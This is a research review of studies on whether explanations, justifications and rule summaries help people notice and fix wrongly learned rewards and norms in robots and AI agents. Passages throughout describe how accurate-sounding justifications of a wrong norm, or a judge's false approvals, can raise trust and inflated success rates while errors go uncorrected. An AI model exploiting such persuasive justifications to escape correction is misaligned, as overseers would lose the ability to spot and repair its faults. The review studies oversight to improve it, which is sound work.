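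A system's acceptance rate can rise while fewer of its formulas are correct. In one of the paper's simulations, the automated judge was set to wrongly accept 10% of the time. One model's apparent success rate reached 92%, while the share of its formulas that were correct fell from 76% to 62.5%. A user with an affirmation bias would have the same effect. The system would finish sooner and have a higher acceptance rate if she checked less carefully.

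Comparing restatements also can't expose a flaw in the requirement itself. If the owner of the blue robot had asked it to reach the flag and stay out of the top row, the restatement would match her words exactly. She would have every reason to accept it, but the robot could still take the route beneath the red one.

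## Finding the cause of a mistake and correcting it

Someone who notices that an agent is doing the wrong thing still has to work out which part of its objective is responsible and give feedback that changes it. Suppose the owner of the coffee robot watches it carry a cup past her laptop and sees that this is wrong. She might think the robot is moving too fast and demonstrate the same path more slowly. That wouldn't help, because the robot would still have no reason to avoid the laptop.

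She might also identify the cause correctly and still fail to correct it. Suppose the robot learned from ten demonstrations that averaged 1.5 steps near the laptop, and she adds three detours with no steps near it. If the robot pools all 13 demonstrations, the average falls only to about 1.2, so it might learn a penalty of 0.5 for each step near the laptop instead of the 3 she has in mind. The direct path would then score −7.5 and the detour −9, so the robot would still carry coffee past the laptop.

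Researchers seldom measure whether an explanation leads to a successful repair. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark to measure this. An AI coding agent is given a broken agent and an explanation of it, and is scored on how much of the lost performance its repair restores. For comparison, another coding agent is given a plain description of the fault. Rachum and colleagues don't expect a perfect score even with this description, because a fault can be harder to fix than to diagnose. They also predict that some explanations will lead to worse repairs than no explanation, because they describe a real symptom that isn't the cause. They have no results yet, and results from an AI coder may not carry over to people.

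### Saying why an agent failed

Explanations can substantially help people diagnose an agent's mistakes. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Olson and others with an agent that played Space Invaders but could not see its own ship. Altered images of the game, used as explanations, raised the rate at which non-experts identified this flaw from 57% to 90%.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested a newer kind of image in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. A world model is a neural network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change when it acts. The researchers trained a second network to run this prediction backwards. Given the action a person wanted, the second network generates a picture of what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to choose that action.

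The researchers recruited 70 people online and showed them four agents making coffee in a simple video game. The recipes were made up so that participants could not rely on common sense to find the answer. The researchers had deliberately trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed. They then moved, removed or blocked something, and the agent failed. All participants watched a video of the failure and saw four still images from it. A randomly chosen 37 of them also saw, with each still, a picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then named the cause by picking one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of being right.

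| What the researchers changed | Correct with expected images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant in every scenario. People with the extra images also reported a lower workload and took no longer, at about three and a half minutes per scenario. They reported more trust (p = 0.034), although every agent they had watched had failed. One item in the trust survey refers to "the tool", so they may have been rating the explanations rather than the agents.

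These agents had the right goal, however, and failed because their surroundings had changed. Someone shown a picture of the kitchen as the agent expected it can therefore diagnose the failure largely by looking for differences. With the coffee robot, the picture might show a table with something blocking the direct path, since an obstacle would make the robot take the detour. Its owner would learn how to get the behaviour she wants today, but not that the robot ignores laptops. Singh and colleagues designed the method for people who can't retrain an agent but can rearrange its surroundings. They did not test whether participants could use it to do so.

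### Naming the feature the robot is unsure about

Merker and colleagues measured the correction itself. Their robot looks for features that its teacher may have neglected, names them, and asks for new demonstrations. It relies on people tending to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. The coffee robot's teacher, for example, kept the cup's tilt steady but not its distance from the laptop.

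What counts as a lot of variation depends on the feature, so the researchers simulated demonstrators who attended to each feature and others who ignored it, and recorded how much it varied in each case. The robot considers every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable one:

P(set | variation) ∝ P(set) × the product, over all features, of P(variation in that feature | attended or neglected)

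Suppose the observed variation in laptop distance is 8 times as likely if the person ignored the laptop as if they attended to it, and the variation in tilt is 20 times as likely if they attended to tilt as if they ignored it. The evidence then favours "ignored only the laptop" over "ignored nothing" by 8 to 1, and over "ignored both" by 20 to 1. A language model supplies P(set), the prior probability of each set of ignored features, by predicting which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task. This keeps the robot from asking about irrelevant features, such as apples.

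The robot still has to ask, because the demonstrations look the same whether the person forgot a feature or doesn't care about it. The method could also miss some gaps. If the practice sessions never exercised a feature, it may have hardly varied and so look well taught.

In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. Each of them tried three conditions, in varying orders:

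- With no guidance, the robot simply asked for demonstrations.
- In the rollout condition, it first carried the mug as its current objective dictated.
- In the explanation condition, it said "I am uncertain how to handle" the neglected feature, and asked the person to focus on it.

Participants gave three demonstrations for a robot that had neglected distance from people and three for one that had neglected distance from the laptop. The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and trained a new reward function. They then used the true objective to score the paths it rated highest, from 0 for the worst available path to 1 for the best.

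| | No guidance | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Average workload | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only the explanation improved rewards on average, and it did significantly better than each of the other conditions (p < 0.001). The gain was small, about 2% of the scale. Without an explanation, people's extra teaching made the robot slightly worse. Workload and preferences did not differ significantly.

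Much of the benefit came from how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. After naming the laptop, it assumed the person was attending to the laptop and little else, and that the earlier demonstrations were informative about everything except the laptop. This avoids the pooling problem in the cup example. When Merker and colleagues had the robot treat all demonstrations alike, the explanation condition's change in score fell to −0.017, no better than the others. When they applied the special interpretation in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation therefore helped largely because the robot could use it to infer what the person was thinking about. This is still an advantage, since a robot that hasn't directed someone's attention has no good reason to assume where it went.

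The explanation also changed what people did. They mostly reported emphasising the feature it named, and became less consistent about the others. After watching a rollout, people often misidentified the neglected feature, although some found it helpful to have a concrete path to fix.

However, participants who knew the cause did not always give a clear correction. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to stay as far away as possible. Others brought the mug closer to the laptop than they had in the other conditions, to show the robot a safe working distance. On average, participants kept almost exactly the same distance from the laptop as they had with no guidance.

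The study tests correction, so it cannot show whether people would notice the mistake unaided. The researchers told participants all four objectives at the start (keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people) and repeated them before each condition. They also said that the robot was bad at the task. The explanation always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen that feature themselves. In simulations, the robot had to find the neglected feature itself, and its questions worked better than questions about random features. Nobody has tested how people respond when the robot names the wrong feature.

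### Choosing between paths

Giving demonstrations is hard work, so in their follow-up Merker and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of simulated paths instead. The twelve participants again learned all the objectives in advance. They answered ten questions for each neglected feature, both with and without an explanation, which was a sentence naming the feature. The explanation significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and this time it also reduced workload (p = 0.002). The reward improved more when the robot also discarded what it had inferred about the neglected feature from the earlier demonstrations.

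In the same paper's simulations, when the earlier teaching had neglected only one feature, this approach improved the reward over the first few questions and then made it worse. If a person compares paths only by their distance from the laptop, the robot learns that distance matters, but not how many extra steps or how much tilt it is worth. The robot keeps increasing the weight it gives this distance, and because the method limits the overall size of the weights, the others shrink. It could end up avoiding the laptop and spilling the coffee. One participant similarly wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the rest. The researchers suggest widening the person's focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this with people.

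### Watching the robot fail

Watching the robot did little to help Merker and colleagues' participants, but it worked well in an earlier study, *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024). In that study, 26 people taught a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid. Each participant gave at most ten sets of five demonstrations. After each set, everyone saw the percentage of starting squares from which the robot now reached a goal. One group also watched the robot try to reach a goal from five squares, with successes and failures in roughly their true proportions.

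Everybody therefore knew when something was wrong, but only the people who watched the robot could see where. All of them got their robot to 100%. Six people in the other group used up all ten sets, and four of those six never reached 100%. One participant reported, "saw no change, so I gave up". By the end, the people who watched the robot also correctly predicted more of its destinations, averaging 4.8 of 5 against 3.9 in the other group, but they did not rate their own understanding any higher.

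The two studies probably disagree because their tasks differed. When Gu and colleagues' robot got stuck in a corner, the problem was obvious, and participants could fix it by demonstrating a route from that corner. In Merker and colleagues' study, a mug passing close to a laptop would look fine to anyone who wasn't thinking about laptops, and participants saw only one rollout before each correction. The grid study also measured competence more than values. The researchers asked participants to teach the robot to go to a preferred goal when that goal was close enough, but the percentage counted reaching either goal as a success.

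### Accepting or rejecting explanations

Instead of giving new demonstrations, a person could correct the explanation. In 2023, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, proposed a loop that works like this:

1. The agent learns a reward function from pairs of paths, given which of each pair is better.
2. A tester picks a situation from the training data and asks the agent to explain its reward there.
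3. The agent gives the reward and how much each feature contributed to it.
4. The tester accepts or rejects this explanation. After a rejection, she either supplies the correct one or says which of two candidates is closer.
5. The agent discards every reward function that conflicts with her answers, and the loop repeats until it passes every test.

One example is a self-driving car whose training data includes dogs only when people are walking them. The car may learn to stop for people and ignore dogs, yet still behave correctly in every situation in the data. But if its explanation for stopping for a dog walker gives the dog almost no weight, a tester can see that it would not stop for a stray dog.

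The loop worked very well in most of the simulations. In a world where the training data contained no lava, agents trained without explanations scored −7.72 on average, while those that went through the loop scored −2.50, the best possible. Saliency maps backfired, though. They showed how much each feature mattered but not whether it was good or bad, and in the dog-walking task, agents corrected with them scored −15.6, compared with −4.19 for agents that had no correction.

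The judges in these experiments were simulated. The researchers generated the feedback from the true reward function and assumed that it was always correct, so the results show what a perfect judge could achieve. Human judges would make mistakes. When a tester accepts an explanation, the agent treats it as exactly right, and in the version for weighted sums it then gives a probability of zero to any reward function that would produce a different explanation. A single wrong approval could therefore rule out the true objective permanently. The experiments with weighted sums used 64 comparisons, and someone with a 95% chance of judging each one correctly would have only about a 4% chance of getting all 64 right. The affirmation bias that Siu and colleagues found in people checking formal rules would be especially harmful here.

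In *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, Wehner proposed a similar cycle for the paired-path explanations described earlier but did not test it with people either. We do not yet know whether either cycle works with human judges.

### Checking whether a repair worked

People who adjust an objective directly need to know whether each change has helped. Retraining the agent to check each change is slow, so two studies tested a score that compares a reward function with an expert's preferences. The score is calculated by counting the pairs of outcomes that the reward function and the expert rank the same way, subtracting the number they rank in opposite ways, and dividing the result by the total number of pairs (with an adjustment for ties).

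For example, suppose a reward function gives a car 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. These numbers look sensible by themselves, but a driving style that crashes one time in ten averages 4 points, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank it below, and comparing the two rankings reveals the mistake. If people agree with the reward function about the other five pairs among these four options, the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

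In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions. When they saw only the functions and an expert's ranking of 12 sample paths, they chose the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time when they also saw a score for how well each function matched the expert's ranking, and 95% when they saw both the score and a chart of the disagreements. This suggests that stating a reward function's weights may not be enough, since even specialists often couldn't tell which of two functions would lead to better behaviour.

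In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. All of them saw 15 pairs of flight paths, with the score their current weights gave each path and the expert's preferred path in each pair. Six also saw an overall score for how well their weights matched the expert's preferences. The researchers trained new agents on each person's final weights. The agents landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group that saw the overall score and 20% of the time in the group that didn't (one-sided test, p = 0.042).

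With so few people, this is weak evidence about the size of the benefit. The average of 20% and standard error of 20 points are possible only if one of the five people without the score succeeded almost completely and the other four failed almost completely. All five had the information to check their weights pair by pair, and they adjusted them about 50 times on average, but most still ended up with an objective that didn't work.

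The score also depends on which paths the expert has ranked. If none of them goes near a laptop, a reward function that ignores laptops can get a perfect score.

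## What is known about justifications and learned norms

An agent that has learned a norm can cite it to justify its actions. The justification may make the agent easier to understand or lead people to trust or excuse it, but it works as a safeguard only if it helps them see that the norm itself is wrong. Researchers have asked people how well they understand such agents and how much they trust them, but none of the studies covered here tested whether a justification helps people recognise a wrongly learned norm.

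### A shopping robot that answers "why" questions

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that justifies a robot's actions from norms written in temporal logic. It uses a version of the shopping robot described earlier, whose owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one. It has a rule to leave with everything on sale and a rule against shoplifting, and the rule against shoplifting again ranks higher.

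The system counts a separate violation for each object, so leaving the watch behind is one violation and leaving both items behind is two. The robot therefore buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

When someone asks why the robot did something, the system goes through these steps:

1. It checks that the robot really did it. If the question is why the robot bought nothing, the answer is that it bought the glasses.
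2. It checks whether the robot could have done otherwise. Buying both items was impossible, and the robot says so.
3. If there was an alternative, the system constructs one and compares the violations in the two plans.
4. The robot answers either that the alternative would have broken more important rules or that it would have been just as good.

For example, the robot might say that it could have left with everything by buying the watch and stealing the glasses, but "that would have broken more important rules". The person can then ask which rules, and why breaking them would have been worse.

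Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot follows its rules perfectly, so no alternative can be better by those rules. The system therefore has no response for cases where the alternative was better, and a robot with a wrong norm will always judge its own actions justified. Suppose it had learned the two rules in the wrong order of importance. It would pick up both items, pay for one and walk out with the other. If asked why, it would truthfully reply that leaving the unpaid item behind would have broken more important rules.

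Most people would reject this answer because they know that shops forbid theft, but they might well accept it if the norm were unfamiliar, such as a hospital's rule about which corridor to use. Asking the robot to list its rules might not help either. The list doesn't show which rule ranks higher, so a robot that steals and one that doesn't could give the same list.

### How people rated the answers

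Kasenberg and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and had usable data from 89. Each person read five short written conversations with the robot, in one of three versions:

- The full version used the system's plain English and included the follow-up questions.
- The literal version had the same content but translated the formulas almost symbol by symbol, as in "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".
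- The brief version, which the researchers wrote by hand, said for example that the alternative was impossible or would have broken more important rules. It didn't describe the alternative or name the rules.

People rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale. In the table, F is the ratio of the differences between groups to the differences within them, so a larger F is stronger evidence that the version mattered.

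| Statement | Effect of version | Variation explained | Full against literal | Full against brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate" | F(2,86) = 14.26, p < .001 | 25% | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| "I understand how the robot makes decisions" | F(2,86) = 16.82, p < .001 | 28% | p < .001 | p = .001 |
| "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way" | F(2,86) = 5.70, p = .005 | 12% | p = .004 | p = .060 |

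The full version got the best ratings, and the other two did not differ significantly on any statement. Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that their method increased trust compared with both alternatives, but the comparison with the brief version fell just short of significance.

The full and literal versions gave the same information about the same robot, so better wording alone raised trust. This may have been reasonable, since people who can understand that a robot refuses to shoplift have a good reason to trust it. But better wording might raise trust just as much in a robot with bad norms, and the study can't rule this out because the norms were always sensible. The researchers had written them, so the robot had not learned any norms that could be wrong.

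The study also didn't test whether people understood the robot correctly. Someone could strongly agree that she understood how the robot makes decisions while wrongly believing that it would steal if it had no money. Asking her to predict what it would do in that case would have revealed the mistake. Agreement with the statement about trust is also weak evidence that people approve of the norms, since a robot can follow bad norms in a principled way.

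### Blame, trust and refusals

Robots sometimes have to break one norm to keep another, and some people will disapprove whichever norm the robot keeps. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 people, that compared justifications with explanations in such cases. An explanation gave the reason for the robot's action, and a justification added the norms and values that the action upheld. Justifications did more to reduce disapproval and restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even when people disagreed morally with what it had done. The researchers conclude that people blame the robot for the particular action but still believe it can generally make trustworthy decisions.

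This is partly reassuring. If people still blame the robot after hearing its justification, they haven't given up their own view and could still report the action as wrong. But a learned norm applies in many situations, so one bad action may be a sign of a bad rule. A supervisor who thinks the robot generally has good judgement may treat the action as a one-off and never look for the rule behind it.

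Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tracked people's trust in a robot over time after it refused to help them. The 38 participants played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate, whose help they needed for some fires. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help because it was getting someone else out of the building, but the players couldn't see this. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy". The other half read that the robot couldn't come because "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first". The robot came 30 seconds later in both cases, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone. Players rated their trust nine times on a scale from 1 to 10.

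| Average trust | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Trust fell sharply in both groups but recovered almost completely among players who got the reason. The difference in trust between the groups at the end was significant (p = 0.026). A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, provides weaker evidence that the reason helped. Webb and colleagues report a significant fall in trust for the "I'm busy" group and a non-significant one for the group that got the reason, but the falls were almost the same size (6.4 and 5.8 points). "I'm busy" is also rather curt, so some of the recovery in the group that got the reason may be due to politeness.

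The players could not check the robot's reason. The reason was true, so the robot deserved the trust it regained. But a robot that had learned a bad norm, such as always finishing its patrol before answering a call, could have replied that it needed to finish checking for trapped people first. Nothing the players saw afterwards would have exposed the problem.

But an absurd justification can make people suspicious. In Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, participants found a justification about eating cookies with friends implausible from a robot but not from a human. They trusted the robot less, suspected more hidden drawbacks in its offer and were less likely to accept it. Such suspicion won't help people much when a wrong norm sounds sensible. Many wrong norms will, because agents infer them from patterns in what people really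 do.

Restored trust is valuable when the norm is right, because a player who trusts the robot keeps calling it to shared fires and doesn't order it to abandon an evacuation. When the norm is wrong, the same trust may stop people from complaining, so the robot doesn't get the feedback it needs to unlearn the norm. A useful justification would raise trust in agents with sound norms and lower it in agents with mistaken ones.

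Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that a social robot's justifications must reflect the process and norms that produced its decision, rather than reassure people afterwards. For example, a robot may drop an object because its grip failed or because it wrongly believed that someone had told it to, and people can tell which happened only if the explanation is accurate. This is a good argument for accuracy, but accuracy is not enough, because a justification that accurately reports a wrong norm still presents the action as right, and people have to discount that to find the mistake.

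### The errors that learned norms contain

Work on an early system shows how hard it is to learn a norm from a single remark. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) gives the example of a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The remark means that the mug belongs to Casey, that the robot mustn't pick it up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. The robot could learn a ban on moving this mug, Casey's things or anybody's things.

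Tan and colleagues' robot learns from examples of what it may and may not do with particular objects. When someone forbids an action, the robot starts by banning that action on all objects. It then adds conditions to the ban, such as the object's owner or colour, until the ban covers few of the objects on which its examples allow the action. Tan and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three norms for the robot to learn, one of which was never to throw away a block that belonged to someone.

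When the robot knew for certain who owned each block and had examples for at least half of the blocks, its rules meant roughly the same as the real norms. When it was unsure about ownership and had examples for only a quarter of the blocks, its rules still predicted 76% of permissions correctly, compared with 58% for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. But with information this poor, the meaning of the learned rules "tended to differ considerably" from that of the real ones, which shows that an agent can get most cases right with the wrong norm.

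If the few blocks the robot has learned not to throw away all happen to be red, it might conclude that it must never throw away red blocks. It could then throw away somebody's blue block and truthfully report that it broke none of its rules. An agent justifies its actions by citing the norms it has, so it won't mention a missing one, just as the coffee robot doesn't mention the laptop in its justification.

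To fix a wrong norm, Tan and colleagues have a person state the correct rule, which is much easier than giving more examples. This may not always work, because the robot narrows the rules people give it to fit the examples it already has. If someone once let it pick up Casey's blue mug, it might narrow "never pick up Casey's things" to cover only Casey's red things. In one of the tests, the robot also added any decision that nobody corrected to its examples. With a learner like this, a justification that persuades someone not to object would also strengthen the wrong norm.

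Language models often learn something close to the real norm but surround it with rules that don't exist. In NormGym, the set of simulated communities that Li and colleagues built, a newcomer spends 200 steps watching what others do and which actions bring a penalty. It then carries its final statement of the norm into new situations. Li and colleagues had another language model sort the rules in these statements into five groups:

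- Correct rules give the defining content of the norm, such as which door to use.
- Partly correct rules capture some of it, such as joining the queue at the back without describing the queue's shape.
- Task-generic rules repeat the newcomer's instructions, such as avoiding collisions.
- Spurious rules add something that the norm neither states nor implies.
- Incorrect rules contradict the norm, for example by naming the wrong door.

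Claude Opus 5, the most successful model in the test, often stated four or more rules for a single norm. Of its rules, 43% were spurious and another 29% only repeated its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated fewer rules, of which 34% were correct or partly correct. In one community, people had to queue in a line that bent to the left. Opus 5 described the queue correctly but also made up an exit route and several areas to keep out of. A reader would find the real norm among other rules that sounded just as reasonable.

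Watching the agent may not reveal the extra rules, because an agent that needlessly avoids an area looks well behaved and receives no penalty. The agent could learn from others who enter the area freely, but the models were bad at this. GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that agents must not move within a distance of six from anyone in another social group. It then observed others make 173 such moves without a penalty, but revised the rule only after it was penalized itself.

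Thirty people rated whether an automated judge had scored some of these stated norms fairly. They saw the real norm, the model's version of it, and the judge's score and reasons. In 70% of 300 cases, they agreed or strongly agreed that the score was fair. This supports the scoring, but it doesn't test whether people can find mistakes without help, and people who check a real agent won't have the correct norm in front of them.

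### Requirements derived from regulations

Software engineers face a similar problem when they turn laws into requirements for software. In *From Regulation to Requirements*, Nair and Anish (2026) used the language model GPT-5 to do this for two European laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. It produced 1,091 requirements, each with a plain-language explanation. The model derived these norms from text rather than behaviour, but it could still get them wrong.

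Six requirements engineers without legal training rated how accurately the requirements reflected the law, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.74 for the GDPR and 3.54 for the AI Act. Low scores came mainly from clauses that contain exceptions or conditions or that grant rights. One requirement scored 1 because it included conditions the software had to respect but didn't specify them.

The model also applied some norms to the wrong subject. Under the GDPR, nobody should restrict the free movement of personal data within the EU. The engineers understood this as a principle of legislation, but the model turned it into a requirement that the software itself "shall not restrict or prohibit the movement of personal data". A programmer who took this literally might remove a sensible access control.

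The engineers nevertheless rated every explanation as plausible, and the average clarity score was above 4.9 out of 5. An explanation counted as plausible if it was reasonable and the requirement supported it. A sensible explanation of a wrong requirement would therefore qualify, so the plausibility ratings couldn't help anyone tell good requirements from bad ones.

Nair and Anish then showed five of the requirements to 25 software practitioners, first without explanations and then with them.

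| | Requirement only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (self-rated, 1 to 5) | 3.29 | 4.17 |
| Confidence in acting on the requirement (1 to 5) | 2.44 | 3.42 |
| Cases in which people raised a concern | 40.0% | 59.2% |

With 25 people and five requirements, the last row is a rise from 50 to 74 cases out of 125. Nair and Anish suggest that the explanations helped people detect ambiguities and unusual cases they hadn't seen before. That may be right, but the study had no control group. Everyone saw the same requirements twice, and people may well notice more on a second reading. The second part of the questionnaire also asked whether the explanation had revealed a new concern, which may have prompted people to look for one.

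The study also did not check whether the concerns were about real errors, so the rise from 40.0% to 59.2% is not evidence of a higher detection rate. Some of the concerns may have been valid, but if all five requirements were sound, the explanations would only have increased the number of false alarms.

Confidence in acting on the requirements rose along with the number of concerns. This is a little odd, though the two increases may have come from different people, or the concerns may have been minor. Participants also said the explanations reduced their need to consult the original regulation. This saves time when a requirement is right, but they would need the regulation to find a mistake.

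### Why none of this measures detection

None of the studies covered here measured how often people recognise that a learned norm is wrong when they see it with its justification. None measured this for rule summaries drawn from preference data either. These summaries describe in words what a system has learned from people's choices between its answers. The closest studies are missing different parts of such a test.

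| Study | Source of the norm | Were any norms wrong? | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and colleagues | Researchers wrote it | No | Whether they understood and trusted the robot |
| Webb and colleagues | Researchers scripted the refusal | No | How much they trusted the robot |
| Li and colleagues | Language models inferred it from behaviour and penalties | Yes, many | Whether a score was fair, with the real norm in view |
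| Nair and Anish | A language model derived it from a law | Not reported for the five requirements shown | Whether they understood it, would act on it and had a concern |

The capture-the-flag experiments asked people to find bad rules and scored their answers, but researchers wrote the rules and no agent justified them.

### What should carry over from rewards and formal rules

Without a direct test, the best available evidence comes from work on reward functions and formal rules. The safeguard depends on the same five steps for norms as for rewards, from an accurate explanation to a person who acts on what she notices. The earlier findings apply better to some steps than to others, because norms have exceptions and carry authority, and people dispute them.

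Agents with explicit rules can state their norms accurately. Kasenberg and colleagues' system, for example, computes its justifications from the same formulas that guide the robot. Results from experiments with accurate explanations should therefore apply to such agents. Those results probably overstate how much explanations from language models would help, because language models can misreport why they act, as the replica in the auditing study did. Even an accurate justification usually covers only the norms involved in one decision, so it reveals less than a full list of weights would.

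Novices given a short list of goals or rewards picked the right behaviour more than 90% of the time, and people would probably understand a simple norm in plain English about as well. But many real norms use vague terms, such as the GDPR's requirement to do some things "without undue delay". Nair and Anish's participants said that explanations clarified such phrases. Making a vague norm precise means choosing one interpretation, though, and readers of the explanation may not realise that there were others.

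Working out what a norm permits is probably as hard as it was for formal rules, which people often misjudged even when they were stated in English. Exceptions make it harder. If a ban on entering a room has exceptions for fires, invitations and deliveries, there are eight combinations to consider, and the agent may have learned the wrong answer for any of them. However, people know far more about everyday norms than about the rules of an invented game. Someone who hears that a robot never touches other people's belongings might immediately think of a suitcase blocking a fire exit. This knowledge may make familiar norms easier to check than the experiments suggest, but it would not help with the arbitrary local norms in NormGym.

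The detection rate from the delivery-robot study is the result least likely to carry over to norms. Participants in that study had a price list, so every plan had a right answer. A norm belongs to a group, and someone who judges a care home's robot by her own preferences may reject sound norms she dislikes and approve mistaken ones that suit her. If the group is divided, there may be no right answer to score her against. Researchers can avoid this problem by using norms that a group has already agreed on or, like Li and colleagues, by inventing norms.

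The delivery robot's contrastive explanations may apply to learned norms better than the detection rate does, because they showed the robot's priorities. A robot that says "I could have helped you, but I would have had to leave someone in the fire" also shows which norm it ranks higher. Kasenberg and colleagues' robot answers follow-up questions this way, so researchers could test whether people notice when the ranking is wrong.

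People are probably less likely to act on what they notice when they think a rule comes from an authority. Someone who gives a robot its goals knows that she chooses them. But when the robot says that it must not do something, she may assume that someone with the authority to make that rule made it, and that the robot knows the rule better than she does. In a hospital, she may often be right. None of the experiments here isolated this effect, but the practitioners who felt less need to consult the regulation may have been deferring in this way.

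Norms have one advantage over private preferences because many people know them. Anyone in a queue can object to a robot that pushes in, whereas only the coffee robot's owner can say how much she minds a slow delivery. If developers collected objections from everyone a robot deals with, they could discover a wrong norm even after its justification had satisfied the supervisor.

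## When explanations raise confidence but not accuracy

Nair and Anish's practitioners felt more confident about acting on a requirement after reading its explanation, but the study didn't test whether their confidence was justified. A result like this could mean that people are overconfident (surer of their verdicts than their accuracy warrants), that the explanation made them more confident than they would otherwise have been, or that it made them more confident in wrong verdicts, which is the real danger for a safeguard.

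Any study that records confidence and accuracy can show overconfidence. To show that explanations raised confidence, a study also needs a group without explanations. To show that explanations raised confidence in mistakes, it also needs to analyze confidence in wrong verdicts separately.

Suppose people judging coffee robots without an explanation are right half the time and 70% confident on average. They are overconfident, but an explanation can't be the cause. Now suppose an explanation raises their average confidence to 80%, and they are still right half the time. If their confidence rose to 90% for right verdicts and stayed at 70% for wrong ones, the explanation helped them tell which verdicts to rely on. If it rose only for wrong verdicts, they are worse off than before.

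### Programmers judging machine-written assertions

In the cleanest test so far, Kaufman and Murali asked 86 programmers to judge machine-written assertions, which are lines of code that stop a program with an error if some condition is false. Each assertion stated what should be true of a function's result, much like a specification. All the participants knew Python, and about two-thirds were professional developers. They judged up to ten assertions each and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

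Participants saw the function, an English description of what it should do, the assertion and, in most cases, a comment explaining the assertion. The comments came in four kinds:

- An exact comment meant the same as the assertion.
- An over-specified comment was stricter than the assertion.
- An under-specified comment left out one of the assertion's conditions.
- An incorrect comment added some conditions and left out others.

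The researchers prepared a correct and a faulty assertion for each of 26 functions, and showed each assertion with one of these comments or with none. The experiment could therefore detect an unwarranted rise in confidence.

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the faulty ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a bias (c) of about 0.3 towards approval. Their average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or faulty and whether they judged it rightly or wrongly, so confidence was almost no guide to accuracy. Because these ratings aren't probabilities, we can't use them to calculate exactly how overconfident the programmers were.

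Kaufman and Murali preregistered a prediction that comments would help. They found no significant benefit, even from exact comments, and the effect of comments did not differ between correct and faulty assertions. The odds of a correct verdict were 0.58 times as high with under-specified comments as with exact ones (p = 0.037). People were right 54.3% of the time with under-specified comments and 62.7% with no comment, but this difference was not significant. They were nonetheless more confident with under-specified comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99, p = 0.005).

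The rise in confidence is a more robust result than the drop in accuracy. It would remain statistically significant after correcting for the comparison of four kinds of comment with no comment, while the drop in accuracy would not remain significant after correcting for the comparison of three kinds with exact comments. Both confidence figures cover right and wrong verdicts together, so they show only that a poor explanation raised confidence without raising accuracy. The rise probably was not limited to right verdicts, since confidence hardly varied with correctness elsewhere in the experiment.

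People read the comments. They spent about 94 seconds on an assertion with no comment, 112 seconds on one with an under-specified comment and 115 seconds on one with an exact comment. The extra time did not make them more accurate.

### How a faulty assertion gets past a reader

One function in the experiment takes two lists and returns the values that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. With the variables renamed, its faulty assertion was:

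```
assert result == sorted([x for x in first if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

In English, the result must equal a sorted list of the values in the first list that are also in the second and that occur exactly once in the result. This is faulty, though it sounds right, because the first list can contain a value more than once. For example, if the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the correct result is a single 1. The assertion finds 1 twice in the first list and builds the list 1, 1, which doesn't match, so it reports an error in a correct function. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was faulty. Of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function, 92% accepted it.

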